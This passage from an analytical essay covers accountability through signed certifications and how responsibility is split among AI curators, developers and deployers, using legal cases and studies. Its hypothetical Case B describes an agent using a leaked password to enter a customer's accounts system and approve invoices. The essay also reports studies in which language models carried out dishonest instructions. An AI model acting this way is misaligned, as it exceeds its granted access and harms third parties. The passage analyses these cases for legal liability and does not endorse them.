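Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed US company to certify, for each quarterly and annual report, that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it is not misleading, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. Knowingly signing a false certificate can bring up to 10 years in prison, and wilfully doing so up to 20.

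In the best-known prosecution, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, on every count in 2005. He had been tried over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part, and some testified that he knew. Even with a signature, prosecutors still had to prove what he knew, which is another reason for a data certificate to name specific checks.

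Research on the wider effects is mixed. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that after the Act companies relied less on accounting adjustments to make their earnings look better and more on real decisions, such as cutting useful spending before the end of a quarter. Executives had apparently moved to methods that were harder for an auditor to challenge. These changes can't all be attributed to the certificates, because the same Act created a new regulator for auditors and required tests of companies' internal controls. Those other measures are the main reason to be careful with the comparison, since a chief executive signs accounts that an outside auditor has also examined, and training data has no equivalent auditor.

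Senior officers who sign also tend to demand signatures from the managers below them. These internal certificates force information up to the senior officers, as intended, but they also spread the risk to the managers. Mei Feng, Weili Ge and colleagues reported in 2011 that finance chiefs at companies caught manipulating their accounts had mostly given in to pressure from chief executives and had little to gain themselves. A data manager who has to sign before a launch could easily be in the same position.

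Foreclosures in the United States show that people may sign sworn statements without knowing the facts if nobody checks. In many states, a lender that wants to take a borrower's house files an affidavit, a sworn statement by somebody with personal knowledge of the debt. As foreclosures multiplied after 2007, lenders and the firms that managed their loans gave the signing to small teams. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC, admitted under oath that he signed around 10,000 documents a month, which allows less than a minute for each in a 160-hour month. He did not have the personal knowledge he claimed in the affidavits. Newspapers called the practice *robo-signing*.

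Courts accepted the affidavits for years after Romanchuk and Bondar's *G* had passed *H*. Most borrowers did not contest their cases, so nobody questioned the signers. The practice came to light in 2010 largely because Thomas Cox, a volunteer lawyer in Maine defending a borrower, questioned Stephan under oath.

Most of the sworn debts were real. Federal regulators sampled about 2,800 foreclosure files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, but that some cases should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower was in bankruptcy. A judge could not tell those cases from the sound ones, because an unread affidavit carried the same signature in both.

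Penalties fell mainly on the companies. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Lorraine Brown, who ran a document company whose staff had forged signatures on more than a million papers, went to prison. Ordinary signers such as Stephan largely escaped punishment, which seems right, since someone else set the quota.

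### Lawyers who certify their citations

Courts keep receiving citations to cases that a language model invented, even though lawyers' citations should be an easy case for a signature rule. A brief cites perhaps 30 cases, the person who signs it can look up each one in a few minutes, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check them too.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which courts dealt with such material. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The number of new cases fell through the year:

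| Quarter of 2026 | New cases |
|---|---|
| January to March | 462 |
| April to June | 435 |
| July to September | 376 |
| October to 23 November | 117 |

At the same pace, the last quarter would end with about 200 cases, although recent decisions may take time to reach the database. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes cases where the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

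The fall in the national total is not good evidence for signature rules, because Charlotin attributes it largely to better models and tools. Federal judges had been issuing orders about AI since 2023, and there were dozens by 2025, but Crowell & Moring's *Judges' AI orders keep trickling in as fake citations persist* records that lawyers kept filing invented cases. Comparing courts with and without such orders, before and after they took effect, would be more informative.

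Court rules on AI use are getting stricter. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a statement on whether they used generative AI. If they did, each must certify that a human reviewed the AI's wording for accuracy and that every citation is real. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that a litigant unsuccessfully objected to such an order, arguing that it intruded on lawyers' confidential work and amounted to legislating from the bench. Florida's Supreme Court instead replaced the varied disclosure and certification orders of local courts with one statewide rule, according to an article in the National Law Review.

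On 20 November the federal appeals court in Denver, the Tenth Circuit, announced that lawyers and people representing themselves will have to certify that a human verified all the authorities and quotations they cite. According to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, from the start of 2027 judges can respond to violations by treating the affected argument as abandoned, striking the document, deciding or dismissing the appeal, imposing a fine, or making the offender pay some of the other side's legal fees. Losing an argument is a threat even to people without a law licence.

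Ryan Walter doubts that more certificates will help. In *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026), he notes that a lawyer's signature in a federal trial court already certifies, under Rule 11, that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law. He argues that a lawyer reckless enough to ignore that certificate will ignore a second one. Walter proposes that filers attach a copy of every case they cite, and that the court's software reject any filing that is missing a copy.

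Hicks is right that an automatic check when a document is filed is better than a punishment months later, but he assumes that nobody can produce the text of an invented case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that first made the problem famous, the judge ordered the lawyers to supply the decisions they had cited, and they filed text that ChatGPT had written. The software would therefore have to compare citations with an independent collection of court records. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, already offers free tools that do this. Similarly, matching training images against a child-protection organisation's list is a better check than reading the developer's own description, because the developer doesn't control the list.

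Some errors would pass either check. A brief can cite a real case for a claim the case doesn't support, and Hicks lists arguments that subtly hurt the client among the mistakes AI makes in legal work. A signature rule tends to reduce the errors that other people can easily spot, and may have little effect on the rest.

Scientists face fewer checks on their references, and the results are worse. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that papers from 2025 contained at least 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Journals commonly require authors to take responsibility for their papers, but an author has no opponent who benefits from checking the references.

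### What delegation does to honesty

A required signature is partly meant to make people behave better, but the direct evidence that it does is poor. In 2012 a widely cited paper reported that people filled in forms more honestly when they signed at the top, before starting, rather than at the bottom. In 2020 the same researchers and two others failed to reproduce the effect in a much larger experiment, and in 2021 the journal retracted the original paper after outside analysts found signs that some of its data were fabricated.

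There is better evidence that people are less honest when they can hand a task to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people reported the results of die rolls for money, with higher numbers earning more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had to instruct a machine to report for them, by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a general goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. Only 12% to 16% of those who set a goal were honest. People who had to write rules cheated much less often than those who set a goal, presumably because they had to tell the machine explicitly to lie.

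The pattern held whether people chose to delegate or had to. In further experiments, participants gave written instructions to human agents or to language models. They did not always ask the models for more cheating than they asked of humans, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

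The stakes were small and nobody signed anything, so the experiments do not measure how a data manager would behave. But they suggest how a certificate might fail. A manager who tells her staff, or an agent, to "get this dataset ready to sign" has set a goal much like those in the experiment, and they might skip a check or drop an awkward result from the report without her asking. If the certificate includes her instructions, an auditor can at least see whether she asked for the results of the checks or for a dataset she could sign.

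Delegating to a program can make people behave better. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, members of a group had to contribute enough money between them or risk losing what they had kept. Groups succeeded more often when each member handed the decisions to a program, probably because this committed them to a plan and they couldn't give up on the group halfway through. Köbis's participants who set goals could profit from a lie without spelling it out, whereas here people decided how much to give when they chose a program. The article also cites earlier work in which people who delegated the sharing of money to other people favoured delegates who gave away the least, so people were already hiding behind delegates before machines made it easier.

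### How people divide blame between a person and a machine

When something goes wrong, a signature affects who gets the blame. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both did, participants blamed the person more. If a filter passes bad data and someone then signs for it, both have missed the problem, much like the car and its driver, and the public may blame the signer more.

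A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. The figure was 50% if the AI had also missed the bleed and 56% if no AI was used. So a machine's warning increases the legal risk for whoever overrules it. This doesn't conflict with the findings about drivers, because Awad and colleagues asked how to divide blame, while Bernstein's jurors decided only whether the doctor was liable. In both studies, people judged the human partly by what the machine had done. A manager who releases a dataset against a classifier's warning should expect to be judged harshly, even if the classifier is usually wrong. She may respond by deferring to the classifier, in which case her judgement adds nothing.

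In 2016, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the most troubling version of this pattern the *moral crumple zone*, an idea she developed in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little real control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators did not realise that a valve had stuck open, because the light on their panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. She also examines Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then had to handle an emergency for which years of automated flying had given them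 little practice. In each case, people far from the control panel had decided how much the operators could see or do.

In a more recent case, the person in the crumple zone deserved some of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was streaming a television show on her phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, and that the company had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could have watched the road, but Uber had given her a dull job that people are known to do badly, and she alone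 faced a criminal charge.

A junior data manager who had to sign for a release she could not delay would be in a position similar to Vasquez's, but with less control.

### Conditions for a useful signature

Accountability can make people check machines more carefully, depending on what they are accountable for. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes erred. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes caused by trusting the aid. Accountability for other goals did not have the same benefit. A manager who has to explain what the checks found is more likely to read the results than one who only has to show that she returned the form on time.

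That experiment and the record of other signatures suggest four tests for a proposed certificate:

1. Can the signer find out the answer in the time allowed? "Staff compared every image with these three lists and removed 2,236 links" passes. "The dataset contains no abuse images" does not.
2. Can the signer refuse, and would a refusal stop the release? A manager who has approved 200 versions of a dataset in a minute each, and never rejected one, is robo-signing.
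3. Does somebody else have the means and a reason to check? Opposing lawyers do this for citations. Borrowers who did not contest their cases could not do it for foreclosures, so a data certificate needs an auditor with access to the data and the power to question staff.
4. Do the penalties reach whoever set the workload and the deadline? A fine on the signer alone would have left GMAC's quota in place.

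The Tenth Circuit's rule does well on all four tests, except that a lawyer can still feel pressure to sign when a client has a deadline. Most versions of a data certificate would fail the third test today because few outsiders can see the data.

An auditor can also plant test items in the data to measure whether the review behind a signature works. For abuse images, these could be harmless pictures whose hashes the auditor has added to the list, and for private information, they could be invented medical records. If reviewers find 45 of 50 planted records, they are probably catching about nine in ten real ones that are equally easy to spot, and the sample should be about 11% larger than 3/*p* to compensate. Planted items also provide the measurement missing from Romanchuk and Bondar's model, because the auditor can give each reviewer more items and see when the detection rate starts to fall.

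## Dividing responsibility among curator, developer and deployer

A manager can accept responsibility only for the part of a pipeline that her organisation controls, and most pipelines involve several organisations. Legislation and contracts already divide some of the responsibility. The EU AI Act sets separate duties for those who make AI systems and those who use them. Dataset publishers use licences to try to leave the risk with whoever downloads the data, and AI companies promise to cover some of their customers' costs from copyright claims.

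### Roles in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the Act, available on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, defines the two main roles, *provider* and *deployer*. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional work. A company that builds a card-design website on somebody else's model and sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider of that system, although it only uses the model. The Act defines no role for a curator, whose dataset matters only through the duties of the developer who trains on it.

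Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cooley attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, records that only one such standard had been published by then.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data for general-purpose models | The model's provider | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
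| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse images | Providers and deployers, under different tests | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

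A provider violates the new ban if it releases, without adequate safeguards, a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, even if nobody on its staff has seen one, whereas a deployer violates it only by using the system to produce them.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out what deployers of high-risk systems will have to do. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, which should make it harder to assign it to a junior employee who has no power to stop the system.

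A company can also move from one role to the other. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting their name on it, substantially modifying it, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but must supply documentation, known failure modes and some technical access to the new provider, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. OpenAI's terms state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating illness. Whether such a sentence is clear enough to qualify for this exemption is untested.

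*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies these rules to examples. In one, a retailer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, then uses it to choose staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. It is much less clear whether lowering the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings would count as one.

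His hospital example comes closest to the problem of an unreviewed pipeline. One vendor's program scores patients' risk before surgery, and another's uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor makes its program more accurate by recalibrating it on newer patients, under a plan that its original assessment covered. The ward program now receives scores unlike those its makers tested it on and may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither vendor has substantially modified anything, so the rule does not shift responsibility, although the combined system has changed.

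For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data) becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. It then has to document only its own changes. This reading is not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for a smaller change. A company could use a hundredth of the original compute to train a model further on ten million scraped photographs, and possibly nobody would have to mention them in a training summary.

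The role-changing rule is hardest to apply to agents. Schnurr imagines a general assistant that is connected to a company's internal systems and starts doing high-risk work that no one deployed it to do. Suppose a manager asks it to "sort out the vacancy" and it ranks the applicants overnight. No person decided to change its purpose, so it is unclear whether anyone has become the provider of a recruitment system.

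### What dataset licences disclaim

LAION released its list of links under a Creative Commons licence that allows almost any use with attribution, and FineWeb has a similar licence. Both offer the material as is. The Creative Commons licence disclaims any promise that the material is accurate, infringes nobody's rights or is free of errors, "whether or not known or discoverable", and excludes the curator's liability as far as the law allows.

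A liability disclaimer in a dataset's licence binds only the curator and people who use the dataset under that licence. A photographer whose picture is in the dataset never agreed to it and can sue either the curator or the developer. Curators cannot license rights they do not own, so the licence does not give a developer permission to copy the photographs. The disclaimer mainly stops the developer from recovering its losses from the curator, and it may not do so if the curator hid a defect it knew about.

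A curator may have a better defence in copyright law than in its licence. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg for copying one of his pictures while building its dataset. According to Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright*, the trial court accepted in 2024 that a European exception for non-commercial research covered LAION, even if companies later used the dataset commercially. That ruling protects a curator that copies pictures to check them and publishes links, as LAION did, but does not clearly protect one that publishes the pictures.

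### What copyright indemnities cover

Large AI companies now indemnify business customers whose outputs lead to a copyright claim, meaning they promise to pay the customer's legal bills and damages. Google Cloud and Anthropic also cover claims over their training data. The promise does not change who infringed, and the copyright owner can still sue the customer.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) list six situations in which the cover for outputs ends:

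- The customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe.
- They disabled, ignored or failed to use a relevant filter or safety feature.
- Somebody modified the output or combined it with products from outside OpenAI.
- They had no right to use the input or fine-tuning files that produced it.
- The claim concerns a trademark used in trade.
- The infringing material came from a third party's offering.

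Read literally, OpenAI's exclusion for modified or combined outputs could leave most real products without cover, since a deployer's software nearly always modifies the model's output or combines it with something else. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a similar exclusion, but it applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the customer's change. If a website crops an infringing picture, the cropping did not cause the claim, so the customer would keep its cover under Anthropic's wording but might lose it under OpenAI's.

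Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers who can configure their own safeguards to instruct the model to avoid infringement, test their product for copied material, deal with any significant copying and keep the test report. Text and code products also need particular filters, while image generators have no extra conditions. A customer who is sued and cannot produce the report loses Microsoft's protection against the copyright claim. The penalty for having no record of a check therefore comes from a private contract, and it could cost a small company more than a Californian fine.

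### Case A: the lighthouse photograph

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a ruined lighthouse in a storm. News sites copy it, and a curator's crawler gathers 300 copies of it among 40 million pictures. The curator publishes the pictures themselves under an "as is" licence without reviewing them. A developer trains an image generator on them and charges a fee per image. A deployer builds a greeting-card website on the generator. A customer types "lighthouse in a storm" and receives a near copy of the photograph. Everyone is in the United States, and nobody had the photographer's permission.

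Because the dataset is public, the photographer can show that her picture is in it, which is often hard to prove. The curator made the copies in the dataset, and the developer made more by downloading them and training on them, so both need a fair-use defence. Clifford Chance counted three US rulings on fair use in AI training by July 2026, none of them about a crawled dataset. Meta and Anthropic won the two that concerned generative models, except over books that Anthropic had taken from pirate libraries. In Meta's case an expert could extract no more than 50 tokens of the authors' books from the model, and in Anthropic's the authors did not allege that users had received copies. The lighthouse photographer has evidence of copying in the model's output, which those plaintiffs lacked.

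The customer did not choose a photograph, so she is probably not responsible for the copy in the output, though she would be responsible for any prints she makes. Choosing between the companies is harder, because the developer's model produced the picture on the developer's servers, while the deployer's website requested and displayed it. A court could hold both directly liable. If the deployer had downloaded the model and run it on its own computers, the developer would have had no direct part in making that copy.

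The developer might also be vicariously liable for the deployer's display, since it can close the account and earns money from each image. Under *Cox*, the curator's contributory liability for the training copies would depend mainly on how it promoted the dataset. Advertising it "for commercial image generators" encourages copying, but whether that copying is infringement depends on the undecided question of fair use. The deployer can ask the developer to indemnify it, unless the deployer's software cropped the picture and the developer's terms resemble OpenAI's.

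Under US copyright law, the fact that nobody knew about the photograph mostly affects the amount of damages. If the photographer had registered the picture in time to claim statutory damages, which require no proof of loss, a judge could reduce the usual minimum from $750 to $200 for an infringer who had no reason to suspect infringement.

Blame depends on a search for duplicates that both the curator and the developer could have run. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that image models can reproduce training pictures almost exactly, and that the ones they extracted had usually appeared many times in the data. Software that groups near-copies would have found all 300 near-copies of the lighthouse picture. A person looking at random pictures would have had to view about 400,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the lighthouse at least once, and seeing it once would not have shown that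 it was repeated or who owned it. An attestation would therefore have helped only if it had named the search for duplicates.

In the tables, "unsettled" marks answers that no US court has clearly given on comparable facts.

| | Curator | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Copied and published the photograph; fair use unsettled | Made the training copies, and probably the output; fair use unsettled | Displayed the output, and may have copied it (unsettled) |
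| Who is liable without acting? | Perhaps, for encouraging the training copies (unsettled) | Perhaps, for the deployer's display (unsettled); may owe an indemnity | Probably not |
| Who knew? | No one | No one | No one |
| Who deserves blame? | Some, for not searching for duplicates | More, because it chose to train on them and could test for copies | Little, if it tested its product |
| What would an attestation have changed? | Might have prevented the copy if it covered duplicates | The same, and a test for copied outputs could have caught it | Nothing about the data, though a test report protects an indemnity like Microsoft's |

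#### If the customer had asked for that photograph

A customer who types the photographer's name and the picture's title has chosen the work, so under *Cablevision* she probably made the copy, although a judge who reasoned like the Munich chamber would point out that the model supplied the picture. If she made the copy, *Cox* probably protects both companies from contributory liability. She also bears some of the blame, because she knew what she was asking for.

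The deployer did nothing differently, yet it may lose its indemnity because OpenAI's exclusion covers what the customer's *users* knew or should have known. If the photographer sues the deployer anyway, the deployer may have to pay for its own defence. Anthropic's equivalent exclusion covers only what its customer knew or should have known. None of this affects liability for the training copies, which the curator and developer made before the deployer became a customer.

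#### If a reviewer had glanced at it

If one of the curator's staff had looked at the photograph for two seconds to check for indecency, the curator's direct liability would be the same, because it had already copied the photograph. The reviewer would not have learned who owned it and would deserve no blame for passing it. But if the photograph had carried a visible agency watermark, the curator would find it hard to call itself an innocent infringer.

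A brief look by the deployer's staff could matter more. A moderator who rejects indecent cards before customers see them resembles LoopNet's employees, who screened uploads. One who picks the lighthouse for the website's gallery resembles Zillow's moderators, and the deployer then probably infringes through that choice, regardless of who is responsible for the original output.

#### If the curator had been warned

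If the photographer had written to the curator six months earlier and nobody had taken the picture down, the damages could rise to the statutory maximum, and the person who ignored the letter would deserve blame. The warning would not change whether the curator infringed directly. A signature is most clearly useful here, because a signed certificate that the curator knew of no unresolved complaints would have been false. The developer's position would change only if the warning reached it, for instance if the curator published a corrected dataset and the developer kept using the old one.

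Some warnings have more force under European law, because owners can opt out of commercial data mining by reserving their rights. A valid reservation removes the copyright exception a commercial developer would otherwise rely on. In Kneschke's case, a Hamburg appeal court held that a reservation in ordinary language was not machine-readable, given the technology of late 2021. Clifford Chance notes that a court might decide differently about today's technology. A developer will find it harder to argue that its crawler could not read "no scraping" on a website if a language model can.

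| Answer in Case A | Customer asked for the photograph | Reviewer glanced at it | Curator had been warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Probably the customer, for the output (unsettled) | Same, unless a moderator selected it for display | Same |
| Who is liable without acting? | Companies escape contributory liability unless they encouraged copying; the indemnity may end | Same, unless a watermark ends the indemnity | Same, since a warning alone is not enough after *Cox* |
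| Who knew? | The customer | Same, unless ownership was visible | The curator |
| Who deserves blame? | Partly the customer | Same, unless the reviewer ignored a watermark | Mostly the curator |
| What would an attestation have changed? | Less, since she was looking for it | Same | Much more, because the curator would have had to deal with the complaint or lie |

### Case B: the overdue invoices

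A building-supplies firm in California runs an agent on its own server that takes instructions from a developer's model. At 6 p.m. a manager tells it to find out why customers have not paid their invoices and "get them moving". The agent can read the firm's mailbox. At 2:40 a.m. it finds a password that a customer's bookkeeper pasted into an email by mistake. It logs in to the customer's accounts system and approves six of the firm's own invoices. The customer finds out at 9 a.m., freezes all payments for two days and pays investigators $60,000.

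The firm's computer entered the customer's system. Under Judge Smith's reasoning in the Amazon case, the developer only sent instructions. But the shopper in that case had chosen the website, while the manager here had not chosen to enter any system, so the federal hacking law may apply to nobody. If the agent had run in the developer's data centre, it would be more plausible that the developer gained access, but not that it intended to.

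A negligence claim is more promising. The manager set a goal that rewarded results, and the firm gave the agent a mailbox full of other people's messages without requiring it to ask before using a new login. Answering such a request would have taken somebody a few minutes the next morning. The developer may also have been careless if its own tests had shown that the agent used passwords it found. California law prevents both companies from arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The main obstacle is that the customer's loss is purely financial, and the law is unsettled on whether altering records in an accounts system counts as property damage.

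The developer's contract probably tries to make the firm bear the loss. OpenAI makes customers responsible for the actions of its agent features and for "oversight appropriate to the task", including reviewing what the agents do. Anthropic makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and for deciding where a human should review outputs. The firm's injured customer signed neither contract, so these terms do not limit its claim against the developer. The terms might help the claim, because a developer that tells its customers to review an agent's actions has evidently foreseen that unreviewed ones can do harm. The developer would also find it awkward to defend selling an agent to work overnight while requiring somebody to review it.

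Between the firm and the developer, however, the terms matter. The indemnities discussed above cover intellectual property, not break-ins. Anthropic's terms also cap most claims at the fees paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses. A firm that had paid $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000 of the $60,000, and perhaps nothing. Anthropic can also ask the customer to defend it against claims over use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. It is unsettled whether an intrusion that nobody at the firm requested counts as the firm's use.

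Rens and Haller (2025), in *Who is responsible for agentic AI?*, would make it easier to hold service providers liable, because they are often best placed to pay. That would help the injured customer if the firm were small or bankrupt. But this firm controlled the mailbox and the goal, and it would have less reason to limit either if the provider always paid. Dividing the loss in proportion to each side's carelessness would give both a reason to be careful, though it needs logs that show what each had set.

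The useful statement would list which accounts the agent could use, which actions needed approval, and who would look at the log, and it would be signed by somebody at the firm who could have withheld those permissions. Attesting to the training data would have changed nothing, because nobody could have predicted this login from reading it, even if it included thousands of articles about leaked passwords.

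| | Curator | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | No | Sent instructions, but probably did not enter the system (unsettled) | Its computer entered, though perhaps nobody intended it (unsettled) |
| Who is liable without acting? | No | Possibly, if it released an agent it had reason to think would do this | Probably, in negligence, unless the rule on financial loss bars the claim (unsettled) |
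| Who knew? | No one | No one at the time | No one until the morning |
| Who deserves blame? | No one | Those who skipped or ignored a relevant test, if there were any | The manager and whoever set the permissions |
| What would an attestation have changed? | Nothing | A signed record of test results would show what it knew | A signed list of permissions might have prevented the entry |

The same three changes of fact move different answers here.

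| Changed fact | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The manager told the agent to use the bookkeeper's password | She intended the access and knew she had no permission, so the hacking law can apply to her and the blame is mainly hers | The developer still only sent instructions, unless it knew what she had asked for |
| An employee tapped "approve" on her phone at 2:40 a.m. | If the message named the customer's system, she may have known enough for intentional access. If it read "Continue with saved login?", she is in a moral crumple zone | The firm still gave the agent the mailbox and chose what the message displayed |
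| The developer had heard of the agent using a found password at another company | The developer was probably negligent, and reckless if staff understood the report and left the agent unchanged | Nobody intended this entry, so the main hacking offences still do not fit |

Warning the curator mattered a great deal to the photographer, but it would not help the customer whose payments were frozen. A warning to the firm would matter at least as much as one to the developer. If the firm's staff read the log at nine, saw the intrusion and restarted the agent the next evening with the same mailbox and goal, they would have understood the risk. If they also turned off the log to avoid finding out, that would probably be wilful blindness.
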